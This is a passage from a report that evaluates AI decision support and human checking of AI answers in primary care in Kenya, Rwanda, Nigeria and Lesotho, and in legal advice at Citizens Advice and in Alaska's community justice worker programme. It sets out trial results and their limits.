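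*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics. Independent physicians judged that officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But the physicians were working from records, so the results could have the same weakness as the academic reviews in Kano.

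A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which then used GPT-4o. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted treatment as having failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

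| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or admission to hospital | 14 patients | 17 patients |
| Adults newly diagnosed with hypertension | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After allowing for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so there may have been a modest benefit or none. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

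Reviewers again rated the records more highly when officers had AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 1.7 times as high as without it. Patients whose officers had AI Consult spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the software cost 4 cents per visit. But the researchers made the cost comparison only after seeing the main results, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

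The trial also examined how officers responded to 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel judged 918 of the AI recommendations to be safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel judged 72% of the officers' decisions to be unjustified. Officers did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 safe recommendations, so neglecting good advice was a bigger problem here than accepting bad advice. The 72% figure may be too high because officers might have had good but unrecorded reasons, such as a patient refusing a test.

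The clinics were urban and had regular audits and feedback, so they may have had less room to improve than rural clinics. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that relying on AI advice could weaken officers' skills over time, but the trial lasted only a few months, which was too short to test this.

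### Rwandan questions and AI answers

The Nigerian and Kenyan workers received AI comments on their own plans. In Rwanda, community health workers instead wrote questions for an expert, and researchers compared the answers from local clinicians and AI models. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected the questions from 101 workers in four districts. The workers recorded them in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and described the patient's symptoms and history, what they thought was wrong and what they had done or advised.

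The workers sent 7,143 questions, and nurses accepted 5,609 of them. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered most of these, as did five AI models. For a random sample of 506 questions, senior doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and understanding of local conditions.

All five models scored higher than the local clinicians on every criterion. In English, Google's Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Across both languages, Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. Four of the models could also answer in Kinyarwanda, and their scores there averaged 0.15 points lower than in English but were still higher than the clinicians'.

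The models surprisingly led on local understanding, where a local clinician should have the advantage, but this criterion measures whether an answer takes local conditions into account in general. A model can score well by suggesting treatment that a typical Rwandan health post could provide, without knowing whether a particular post ran out of malaria medicine yesterday.

The comparison probably favors the models in other ways too. The evaluators seemed to prefer long, structured answers, and the clinicians' answers were short. The clinicians lost the most points for omissions, where general practitioners averaged 3.38, but did better on avoiding irrelevant material, at 4.02. They earned a fixed sum per answer, so they had little reason to write more. A short answer may be enough for a worker who can ask a follow-up question, but the study allowed only one answer per question.

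People also checked and corrected the questions before the models received them. Nurses rejected 21% of the recordings because they were inaudible, lacked necessary information or didn't follow the required structure. Linguists corrected the transcripts and translations. A Rwandan system produced the first 2,784 translations, and the linguists left only 586 of them unchanged. GPT-4o produced the other 2,825, and 2,711 of those needed no changes. A live service would have to pay for this help or do without most of it.

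*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a smaller Nigerian study, compared the written answers that 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos gave with and without ChatGPT-3.5. Reviewers preferred the answers written with its help, but they were again judging the text rather than patient care.

Another study in Rwanda uses real consultations. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced that enrolment began in July 2025. PATH, a global health nonprofit, calls the study a "silent" trial because it doesn't change patients' care. The trial can show whether AI advice would have been better than the workers' decisions, but not whether workers would have followed it. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

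### What a checker adds when the model knows more

The Rwandan results weaken the case for having a local clinician approve AI answers, because checking a strong system can add more errors than it removes. About 4% of the recommendations behind Penda's red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, which is close to the error rate in the earlier example. In that example, a reviewer who caught half of the errors would add more than they removed if they spoiled more than one good answer in fifty. Penda's officers departed from good advice far more often than that.

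Approving every answer would also be expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid evaluators $9.17 for each question and its answers, and calculated the cost of a national service if each check cost a tenth of that. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, the checks would cost over $13 million a year. An AI answer costs less than half a cent. Reviewing a random one in twenty answers would cost about $700,000 a year. That might be enough to show how often the system goes wrong, but it would leave most mistakes uncorrected.

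The worker with the patient can still supply information the model lacks, such as a malaria test result or a count of a child's breaths, which patients on their own may not provide. In a trial reported in Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), people who asked chatbots about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. This suggests training workers more in examining patients and describing what they find than in judging the medical reasoning in a finished answer. In Kano, the workers seldom followed the AI system's requests for more information, so a service might have to require answers to the most important requests before it gives treatment advice.

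In another arrangement, tried in Nigeria, experts check the advice after the worker has heard it. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes CHEWA, a free telephone service for community health extension workers in the states of Kano and Oyo. A worker can call from a basic phone without internet access, ask a question and hear an AI answer. Medical experts read the transcripts the same day. If they find unsafe advice, one of them calls the worker with a correction, and the team tries to reach the patient.

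This way, patients don't have to wait for approval, and the reviewers can correct a wrong prescription before the patient has taken many doses. Reviewing advice afterwards is less useful in an emergency, when the first hour matters most. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) explains that earlier Nigerian research found good results when such workers could telephone a physician. The trial tests whether AI can provide similar support without a physician on each call, though experts still need to read the transcripts.

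The trial began recruiting patients on 26 June 2025, with 100 workers and a target of about 3,000 patient encounters. No results had appeared by early December 2026. The share of answers that needed a corrective call would measure danger more directly than the workers' satisfaction.

### Blood pressure treatment in Lesotho

The clearest gain for patients came from a trial that didn't use generative AI. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026) describes how lay workers in rural Lesotho treated high blood pressure with a tablet app that followed fixed rules. Villagers elect these workers, who have no formal medical education. For the trial, they received a week of training in measurement, diagnosis and data collection, and those who would treat patients received two more days.

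The researchers randomly divided 103 villages into two groups. Workers in both groups screened adults at home and found 547 eligible people whose blood pressure was 140/90 or higher. In one group of villages, the worker prescribed medicine, delivered it and adjusted the dose. In the other, she gave advice on diet and exercise and referred the patient to a clinic. More than half of the villages were over 10 kilometres from a clinic or separated from it by a mountain or river.

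The app specified how to measure blood pressure and what to do about it. The patient sat still for five minutes, and an automatic device took three readings a minute apart. The app averaged the last two. Unless the reading was very high, diagnosis required high readings on two different days. The worker could then prescribe one pill containing two common drugs, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide, at a low or a high dose. If the high dose didn't work, or if the patient had side effects or warning signs, the app told the worker to refer the patient to a clinic.

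| After 12 months | Treatment by village worker | Referral to clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 140/90 | 156 of 271 (58%) | 130 of 272 (48%) |
| Began treatment, among those untreated at the start | 88% | 37% |
| Deaths | 3 | 6 |
| Other serious adverse events | 0 | 2 |
| Stopped a drug because of side effects | 9 | 0 |

About one more person in ten had controlled blood pressure in villages where workers gave treatment than in villages where they referred people for it. The odds of control were 1.52 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 2.29, which only just excludes no effect. These figures count everyone without a final reading as uncontrolled. Among people with a final reading, 69% had controlled blood pressure in the treatment villages and 55% in the referral villages.

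All nine side effects were swollen ankles, a known effect of amlodipine, and the swelling went away after patients changed medicine. There were too few deaths to show that treatment by village workers saved lives, but the trial gave no sign that it was more dangerous than referral.

The workers who treated patients also measured the results, and they knew which group their village was in. They used an automatic device and a fixed calculation, which leave less room for bias than personal judgement but don't eliminate it. The workers also received $20 a month for the study on top of their usual $40. Both groups received the extra money, so it can't explain the difference between them, but a national programme might have to pay it too.

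The trial also does not show how much the app contributed, because no workers prescribed medicine without it. Much of the benefit probably came from bringing pills to people who would not otherwise have travelled to a clinic. Still, the app presumably helped make it safe for workers with so little training to prescribe.

### Fixed rules and open-ended advice

The Lesotho workers had a much easier decision than the workers in Kano. The device gave them a number, and the app compared it with a fixed limit and offered a few possible actions. They mainly had to measure properly and recognise when the app's questions applied. A Kano worker had to turn a conversation into a description, then judge whether each of several recommendations was right and choose among them. Those recommendations might concern any disease, test or drug.

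Experts can also check a set of rules before anyone uses it. Suppose an app considers three ranges of blood pressure, three treatments (none, low dose and high dose) and whether there is a warning sign. A physician could review the action for all 18 combinations in an afternoon. With a language model, experts can test only a sample of the possible notes, and a small change in wording may produce different advice. Reviewing the rules resembles source vetting, but it covers every action the app can recommend, not just the documents behind it.

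Mistakes in Lesotho were also easier to notice and correct. If the low dose failed, the next reading would show it, and the worker could raise the dose or refer the patient. The Kano workers didn't treat the patients, so they never learned which recommendations would have worked and had little chance to get better at choosing.

Fixed rules also have drawbacks. In Lesotho, everyone received the same two drugs, though Gerber and colleagues say that people with diabetes or kidney disease would have done better with a different one. Rules also work only for the conditions they were programmed to cover. Penda used rules for some common conditions before it built AI Consult, but they couldn't cover the variety of problems patients brought to its clinics. A rural service could use rules for common conditions that a worker can measure and a language model for the rest, and refer patients when the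 worker can't obtain the information the model needs.

The setting matters as well as the software. The Kano clinics told their AI system that patients rarely returned, which is a reason to give low priority to a disease that needs years of treatment. In Lesotho the worker lived in the patient's village, so she could come back to take another measurement and bring more pills.

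## Citizens Advice: supervisors approve AI answers to legal questions

Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice on benefits, debt, housing and other legal problems in cities and rural areas across England and Wales. Its experience matters for rural services because its supervisors approved AI answers during their daily work, while the evidence on Ghanaian officers comes from training sessions. Citizens Advice's *85 years of the people’s champion* (2025) lists 236 local charities, with about 10,000 staff and 19,500 volunteers across the whole service. They helped 2.71 million people in 2024–25.

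### How Caddy works

The local Citizens Advice charity for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, developed an AI assistant called Caddy with i.AI, a British government team that builds AI tools for public services. Before Caddy, a trainee adviser with a difficult question messaged a supervisor, who worked out the answer and typed a reply. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, which is based on a March 2025 talk by Stuart Pearson of the Manchester team, describes the new process.

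Suppose a man phones because his benefit payment has stopped. The adviser asks about his circumstances and types a question to Caddy in the office's usual chat software. Caddy searches the government website GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and a language model drafts an answer with links to the pages it used. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it if necessary, and clicks a thumbs up or thumbs down. If she approves it, the adviser receives the answer with her comments and explains it in his own words to the client, who never deals with Caddy.

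The links let the supervisor compare the draft with the rule, but she hasn't spoken to the client. If the adviser never asked whether he lives with a partner, whose income may count against his claim, the supervisor could approve an answer that states the rules correctly but doesn't fit his situation.

### What the trial measured

i.AI ran a randomised trial, and Citizens Advice ran a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices. i.AI seems not to have published a full evaluation of the trial. The public evidence is a short summary, i.AI's *Caddy*, and a blog post reported in UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. The results cover more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, but neither account gives the number of advisers or explains how i.AI assigned them to groups. It is also unclear whether the trial and the pilot were separate, because i.AI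 credits the main result to the trial and Stanford Law School credits it to the pilot.

| Outcome | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of drafts | 80% good enough to pass on without revision | Supervisors' decisions |
| Response time | About 4 minutes, down from 10 | Time to draft, approve and return an answer |
| Confidence | Advisers with Caddy twice as likely to say they were confident | Advisers' own reports, compared with a control group |
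| Problems resolved | Advisers with Caddy 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the problem | Advisers' own reports, compared with a control group |

Stanford Law School treats the 80% as the share of correct answers, but it is only the share that reviewers accepted, as with the Ghanaian drafts. A larger trial of the same kind would not show how many answers were correct. It would only reduce the error due to chance, which is already just two or three percentage points with about 1,000 drafts.

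i.AI used a stricter test for Medguard, a research project on whether AI can spot unsafe prescriptions. Experts reviewed 277 cases, and the system found every relevant problem and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of them, according to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*. The main weakness was reasoning about the patient's circumstances, not medical knowledge. An expert review of complete legal cases might likewise find problems that a supervisor can't see in a short question and answer.

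The results on confidence and resolved problems are stronger than a simple survey because they have a control group. But the advisers knew whether they had Caddy, and their confidence doesn't show that their answers were right. The ratios also have no published baseline, so "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 20% to 40% of advisers or from 45% to 90%. i.AI's summary says that advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times more likely to resolve clients' problems, but the blog post refers only to what advisers said. Nobody appears to have asked the clients whether their benefit was restored or their eviction stopped.

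The Centre for Homelessness Impact describes a trial of a housing-advice chatbot that has a more useful measure. The trial will test whether access to the chatbot reduces the number of people councils have a legal duty to help because they are homeless or about to be.

The time saving is plausible because a supervisor can usually read a draft faster than she can research and type one. A fall from ten minutes to four is 60%, although Stanford Law School calls it 50%. In a Sky News report carried by More Radio, the average phone call instead fell from eight minutes to four. A call that included a four-minute wait would last longer than four minutes, so the two figures must come from different sets of calls, or one account has confused call length with response time. None of the accounts reports how many minutes supervisors spent on each draft, which another service would need to know to work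 out its staffing.

*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) reports that such trials are difficult because developers keep changing a tool while researchers are testing it, and some people in control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool. It doesn't link the borrowing to Caddy, but if borrowing did happen in that trial, the results would probably have understated Caddy's effects.

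### Why some drafts fell short

Caddy's two sources did not always cover specialised benefit and debt cases, and it gave worse answers to vague or incomplete questions. The Manchester team planned to add sources, train advisers to write clearer questions, and have Caddy ask for missing details. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that publishes handbooks on benefits law, is now helping to supply material for Caddy, according to CPAG's recorded discussion among people who run advice services (*Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector*, 2026).

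Adding sources may also make an AI's answers worse. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, where an AI assistant helped policy experts answer questions from regional officers. The answers seemed less useful when the documents covered many parts of a complicated subject. Caddy reduces this problem by sorting questions by topic before it answers them.

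The education experiment also tested how to divide work between AI and a human expert. The assistant could not give good answers to questions that depended on local circumstances, but it was very helpful when an expert who knew those circumstances needed to find the relevant part of the national guidance. dxw, the company that ran the experiment with the department, concludes that users must be able to recognise inaccurate answers. A trainee who asks Caddy about an unfamiliar benefit often can't, so the supervisor's approval matters.

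### Pressure to skip the supervisor

Advice services have few supervisors to spare. Legal Futures' *Advice agencies call for national strategies to tackle “workforce crisis”* reports that the average British advice service needs three more advisers, and that cases in 2024–25 were 40% above the average for 2018–2022. During Caddy's pilot, some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor, and the team began to consider allowing this for experienced staff.

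Supervisors approved 80% of Caddy's drafts, but nobody could tell which drafts needed changes until a supervisor had read them all. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts need changes, and advisers release 60 without a supervisor's review. If those 60 are no better than the rest, 12 faulty drafts skip review. If advisers choose well and only 5% of the 60 need changes, three do. Advisers may still catch some of these, but they have less experience than supervisors.

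Caddy's records could show which topics are safe enough. SCVO's *Building Caddy*, a Q&A between Pearson and Scottish charities, says that a dashboard tracks what advisers ask about. Citizens Advice could calculate how often supervisors change the drafts on each topic. If supervisors notice the mistakes, 300 drafts in a row without a change would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% need one, by the rule of thumb in the Chuzhou example.

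Self-approval could also affect how advisers learn. In the CPAG discussion, Lindsey Poole of the Advice Services Alliance, which runs a quality standard for advice services, worried that AI tools could improve beginners' work while making skilled advisers less skilled. Her main example was automated case notes. Advisers think a case through as they write it up, and supervisors use the notes to see who needs training. Supervisors' corrections to Caddy's drafts could also help advisers learn, but an adviser who approves her own answers would no longer receive those corrections.

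The Manchester team also wanted to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review, and that might eventually supply a chatbot for clients. Pearson told the Scottish charities that the supervisor was "a crucial safeguard", but also that the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. The bank would have the same problems with poor matches and outdated answers as Pezego's store. Matching is especially hard for legal questions, because two tenants can ask the same question about a rent increase and need different answers if they signed different kinds of tenancy agreement.

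The same local charity has already built a chatbot, Sparky, that answers clients directly. It gives general energy advice at any hour and passes complex questions from vulnerable users to an adviser. This referral model departs from Caddy's original principle that clients must always speak to a human. Sparky's nomination in Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025) mentions talks with the national charity about a "client facing Caddy". It praises Sparky's safeguards but gives no figures on wrong answers or missed referrals.

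### The rollout in 2026

Citizens Advice had planned to introduce Caddy nationally in 2025. By July 2026 more than 40 local offices were using it and over 70 were on a waiting list, according to *Building better frontline services*. i.AI hopes to reach all of the roughly 250 offices. It also reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, which measures how much they like Caddy and is separate from the 80% of drafts that supervisors approved.

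Since the expansion, people may no longer review every answer. i.AI's earlier summary says that advisers and supervisors always review Caddy's answers before clients receive them, but the 2026 page says that Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed". i.AI doesn't explain who or what decides that a check is needed, or how many answers still get one. The newer wording could be imprecise, but it fits the earlier plans for self-approval and automation.

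If the check has become optional, the trial tested a different service from the one most offices will receive. A supervisor reviewed every draft in the trial, which produced both the 80% approval rate and the advisers' reported confidence. Advisers may have felt confident partly because a supervisor had approved the answer, and the trial can't separate that from the effect of the AI draft.

An office that stops checking AI answers is still responsible for the advice. In the CPAG discussion, Dalibor Warburton of AdviceUK, a membership body that also insures advice services, said that AI had changed nothing fundamental and that an organisation is responsible under its insurance for advice that a client believes came from it.

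### Debt letters checked by the adviser who gave the advice

The Money Advice Trust, which runs the National Debtline telephone service, sends each client a letter after a call to confirm the advice. These letters are automated and fairly general. In two pilots, the Trust used AI to draft a more personal version from the call transcript, client records and a model letter. The adviser who had taken the call reviewed the draft, and so already knew what advice it should contain.

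Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) reports on two pilots with twenty advisers each. The advisers reviewed 191 letters in the first pilot and 370 in the second, after the developers had refined the model.

| Adviser's judgement of the letter | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Leaves out something expected | 13.2% | 13.2% |
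| Includes something that should not be there | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Has inaccurate or confusing language | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| Has none of these problems | 34.6% | 46.2% |

These judgements are better evidence of accuracy than Caddy's approval rate, because the advisers could compare each letter with what they had said. They are still not evidence that the advice itself was right. If an adviser gave the wrong deadline on the phone, a letter that repeated it would count as correct.

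Refining the model made it less likely to add unwanted material but did not reduce omissions. Even in the second pilot, nearly one letter in five misstated the advice, although the model had a transcript of the call. Working out the legal answer from a short question is harder than writing up advice from a transcript.

Advisers also rated 48.1% of letters as fine to send unchanged, 44.6% as usable after an edit of no more than two or three minutes, and 7.3% as unusable. If these ratings come from the second pilot, as seems likely, 178 letters were fine to send but only 171 had no problems, so advisers approved at least seven letters in which they had noticed a fault. Another 70 letters misstated the advice, but only 27 were unusable, so advisers rated at least 43 of the letters with misstatements as usable, either unchanged or after a quick edit.

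The existing letters go out automatically, so reviewing AI drafts, even with quick edits, would add work to every call in return for a clearer letter. The Trust plans to test whether clients do better with the new letters. Joseph (2026) writes for the Trust in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that people must always review the drafts, but the Trust's own presentation still lists the level of human oversight as an open question.

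### Clients who believe the chatbot

Caddy's supervisors check an AI answer before the client hears it, but clients have increasingly had an answer from a chatbot before they contact an adviser. *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, Citizens Advice's July 2026 response to a review of AI in financial services, reports that some clients don't believe advisers who contradict a chatbot, and that others have acted on bad chatbot advice and been harmed as a result. Advisers have also seen chatbots cite court cases that don't exist.

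The response gives no numbers, so the problem could be common or rare. Advisers also see a skewed sample, because people whose chatbot gave them good advice have less reason to call. But the reports are consistent with what Baljit Badesha, director of Nucleus Legal Advice, described in the CPAG discussion. He said some clients arrive having already decided to apply for a debt relief order, a legal procedure that can write off the debts of people with little income or property. His advisers then have to "rewind the interview" and ask how the order would affect the client's housing. The order could leave the client homeless, depending on the tenancy, the landlord and the local council's policy.

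Badesha also described long emails that clients had written with ChatGPT. The emails raise many legal points and present only the strengths of the case, so staff struggle to find the real problem. He said that clients who speak English as a second language use AI more than others, and that a polished email can hide how much help they need.

### Settling a disagreement

An adviser shouldn't assume that the chatbot is wrong. ODI, a data research organisation, found chatbots generally accurate on questions about British government services, though some answers were seriously wrong. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, the adviser is right with probability *a* and the chatbot with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

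*a*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

If the adviser is right 95% of the time and the chatbot 90%, the adviser is right in only about 68% of their disagreements. If both are right equally often, each is right in half of them. A client can therefore reasonably doubt the adviser, and the adviser should look up the answer again instead of relying on her position.

The adviser can first check what the client asked the chatbot, because it may have answered correctly for Scotland, for last year's benefit rates, or for a different kind of tenancy. She can then open the official guidance or regulation with the client and find the sentence that answers the question. If the chatbot cited a court case, they can search for it in a public database of judgments. Caddy's links make this quicker, because the adviser can show the client the page behind the answer. If the rule supports the chatbot,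 the adviser should say so and correct her own advice.

Showing the rule won't settle every disagreement. The official page may confirm that the client who wants a debt relief order qualifies, as the chatbot told him. But the adviser's objection concerns his home, so she needs to show him his tenancy agreement and the council's policy, or phone the landlord with the client's permission. If the guidance is unclear, a supervisor or specialist can decide, but the adviser should first make sure the client doesn't miss a deadline while waiting.

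Some clients can't check the rule themselves. Citizens Advice's annual report quotes a volunteer who sometimes helps people who cannot read or write. The service also helps almost three times as many people by phone as face to face, and an adviser on the phone can't point to a line on a page. She can read the sentence aloud, explain how it applies, and send the link in a letter so a relative can check it. Badesha has found that a clear plan at the start of a case also helps clients trust the adviser. That trust is useful when the advice is right, but a client who can't read the rule has little protection against a mistake.

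## Non-lawyer legal helpers in rural Alaska and Kenya

A trainee at Citizens Advice can get an AI answer approved within minutes because a supervisor is on hand, but in much of rural Alaska the nearest lawyer is a flight away. *Community Justice Workers* (Anderson, Carver and Onders, 2024) reports five lawyers for more than 27,000 people in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, a region roughly the size of New York State. Only one of the five does civil legal aid. The Bering Strait region has three lawyers for almost 10,000 people in 20 villages. No roads connect these villages to each other or to the rest of the state, so people travel by small plane, boat or snow machine.

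Alaska Legal Services Corporation (ALSC) is the only statewide provider of free, comprehensive civil legal aid. Its director told KTOO, in *Nonattorney advocates to represent Alaskans in court under new waiver*, that it turns away half the people who ask for help. In 2024 it had 25 lawyers for about 121,400 eligible people, or one for every 4,900. ALSC's *Community Justice Worker Program* now gives a ratio of one lawyer for every 10,000, perhaps because it counts eligible people differently. At either ratio, ALSC's lawyers could not check every AI answer their potential clients receive.

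### A model from village health care

ALSC borrowed its solution from Alaska's tribal health system, which trains villagers as community health aides. The programme grew out of efforts to treat tuberculosis in the villages in the 1940s and 1950s, and about 550 aides now work in more than 170 villages. Communities choose their own aides. A manual lists the questions aides should ask and the examinations they should do at every visit, and physicians supervise them from regional hospitals that may be hundreds of miles away.

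The legal version began with a 2018 grant. ALSC recruits tribal employees, health aides, social service workers and other residents, mostly as volunteers. Legal experts write the courses, and the Alaska Native Tribal Health Consortium turns them into online lessons that work on a slow connection and require only an eighth-grade reading level. Each course covers one subject and includes tests along the way.

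According to Norris, in *Community Justice Worker Model in Alaska*, all trainees start with a course in legal ethics. They then choose subjects such as food benefits, wills, debt collection or the Indian Child Welfare Act, a federal law on the custody of Native American children.

Narrow training should help people check AI advice on the subject they studied. A volunteer who studies only food benefits can learn every deadline that matters and notice when a chatbot gets one wrong. She may be no better than someone with no training at spotting a mistake about eviction, so she also needs to know when to call a lawyer.

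### Food benefits and what they were worth

In autumn 2022 Alaska fell months behind on applications to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal benefit often called food stamps. Federal rules allow 30 days to process an application, or seven in urgent cases, but some people waited up to ten months. Many did not realise that the delay was a legal problem. Someone who thinks the benefits office is just slow has no reason to ask a chatbot a legal question, but a trained neighbour who hears about the wait can recognise that the office has missed a legal deadline.

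ALSC closed 3,093 SNAP cases in 2023, up from 125 in 2022. Anderson, Carver and Onders report that volunteer justice workers recovered $1.43 million in benefits during the crisis. Anderson and Carver run ALSC's resource centre for justice workers.

In 2025 the American Bar Foundation, a legal research institute, published a broader study by Burnett, Sandefur and Teufel, *Analysis of the Social and Economic Impact*. It covers ALSC's case records from December 2021 to mid-March 2025.

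| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| SNAP cases | Over 1,400, of which 73% led to documented benefits |
| SNAP benefits recovered | $23.6 million, for about 850 households and 2,800 people |
| Wills completed | 180 |
| Clients | 60% Alaska Native or American Indian; 26.5% with a disability; 11.9% had experienced partner violence |
| Places reached | Over half of Alaska's zip codes, including places with no lawyer or road |
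| Location of clients | More outside the three largest metropolitan areas than inside them |

The programme clearly reached places that lawyers don't, but it is harder to say how much of the money clients would have received without its help. ALSC paid for the study, and Burnett and colleagues describe no comparison group. The state was still working through its backlog, so some families would eventually have received their benefits anyway.

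The $23.6 million is also more than sixteen times the earlier $1.43 million. The later figure covers a longer period, and Alaska Legal Services Corporation's *New Research Shows Social and Economic Impact of ALSC’s CJW Program* (2025) explains that it includes cases handled by staff as well as volunteers. The $23.6 million averages about $27,800 per household, or nearly $2,800 a month over a ten-month delay, which seems too much for food benefits alone for a household of three or four. The total may include benefits that families received after the delay ended.

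Burnett and colleagues add $14.5 million for the wider effect on local economies. They use a multiplier from Moody's Analytics, an economic research company, to estimate the further activity that occurs when families spend their benefits:

added local value = benefits × (multiplier − 1)

The published totals imply a multiplier of about 1.61, meaning that each dollar of benefits generates another 61 cents of economic activity. That may be too high for a remote village, where groceries arrive by plane or barge and much of the money families spend on them goes to suppliers elsewhere.

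The study's best-known figure, a return of about $25 for every dollar spent, applies to one federal grant for legal help after disasters, not the whole programme. If only a quarter of the benefits depended on the justice workers' help, the return would be about $6, and it would exceed the cost as long as that share was above 4%. SNAP payments are also a transfer from federal taxpayers, so the country as a whole gains less than the clients do. Still, families who have been going without benefit from getting food money months earlier.

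None of these results concern AI. Burnett and colleagues list the role of generative AI in justice work among the questions still to study.

### Why a neighbour may hesitate to correct a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she has 30 days to respond to an eviction case, but a librarian knows the limit is 10 days. The librarian can safely show the tenant the law, because that is general information. Telling her "you must reply by Friday" applies the law to her case, which many American states treat as legal advice that only a lawyer may give.

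Rules against non-lawyers giving legal advice protect people from confident amateurs, who can replace a chatbot's correct answer with a wrong one. But where there is no lawyer, a tenant who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot may have no one to correct it if a librarian is not allowed to.

Alaska's criminal rule against the unauthorised practice of law is unusually narrow for a US state. Section 08.08.230 of the Alaska Statutes makes unauthorised practice a class A misdemeanour and leaves the definition to the bar rules. Under the Alaska Supreme Court's *Order No. 924* (1988), a person meets that definition only if they claim to be an attorney and also either represent someone before a court or similar body or take payment for legal advice or documents. An unpaid neighbour who makes clear that she isn't a lawyer does not appear to meet it.

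Alaska has a much broader definition for disbarred and most suspended lawyers. The court's *Order No. 1017* (1989) includes "providing advice or preparing documents for another which affect legal rights or duties", with no mention of payment. If a state applied similar wording to everyone, the rule could cover a librarian who corrects a deadline for free.

Few people will look up their state's definition of practising law before deciding whether to help, and even organisations have wanted reassurance. In its *Report of Special Committee on Defining the Practice of Law* (2011), the State Bar of Michigan supported a definition that would expressly allow legal assistance centres to keep helping people who couldn't afford a lawyer.

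### What Rule 43.5 changes

In November 2022, the Alaska Supreme Court created a way for non-lawyers to do limited legal work. Under Rule 43.5 of the Alaska Bar Rules, Alaska Legal Services Corporation (ALSC) must train each worker in professional conduct, the relevant area of law and the procedures of the court or agency. ALSC then applies to the bar's Board of Governors, which can grant a waiver for the worker to practice in that area only. The worker may use the waiver only for ALSC's clients and under its supervision, and must tell clients in writing that she isn't a lawyer and get their written consent.

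LawNext's *Alaska Offers Practical Approach to A2J Crisis* points out that approved workers can help without fear of being accused of unauthorised practice. But the rule took more than three years to put into use. In January 2026, the board approved the first workers to help people seek domestic violence protective orders, which can require an abuser to stay away. Norris describes ten weeks of training for this work, with a weekly online class, court observation and a mock trial. The training is open to people who work or volunteer at agencies that help survivors of domestic or sexual violence.

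The SNAP cases in the American Bar Foundation study therefore seem to predate the first waiver. That fits Alaska's narrow definition of unauthorised practice, and it means the study can't show how well non-lawyers do in court.

Authorisation also makes it clearer who answers for a mistake. If a neighbour gives the wrong deadline, the tenant may have nobody to complain to. A worker with a waiver is subject to the same disciplinary rules as a member of the bar, and ALSC is responsible for supervising her. ALSC must also report to the court and the board every quarter on client numbers, case outcomes and complaints of harm. The rule makes no exception for AI, so a worker who passes on a chatbot's mistake should be as accountable for it as for her own. But the rule doesn't settle who would compensate the client or require a lawyer to approve each piece of advice, as supervisors did in Caddy's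 trial.

Other places are adopting the idea. In *'Community Justice' Plan Aims To Meet DC Legal Needs*, Johnson (2026) reports that a programme in Washington, D.C., would take effect on 6 April 2026. Legal service providers would train and manage the workers. She also lists programmes in Arizona, Delaware, Hawaii and Utah. Norris counts fourteen states and Washington, D.C., but that figure includes places that have only proposed rules.

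### Invented citations from people without lawyers

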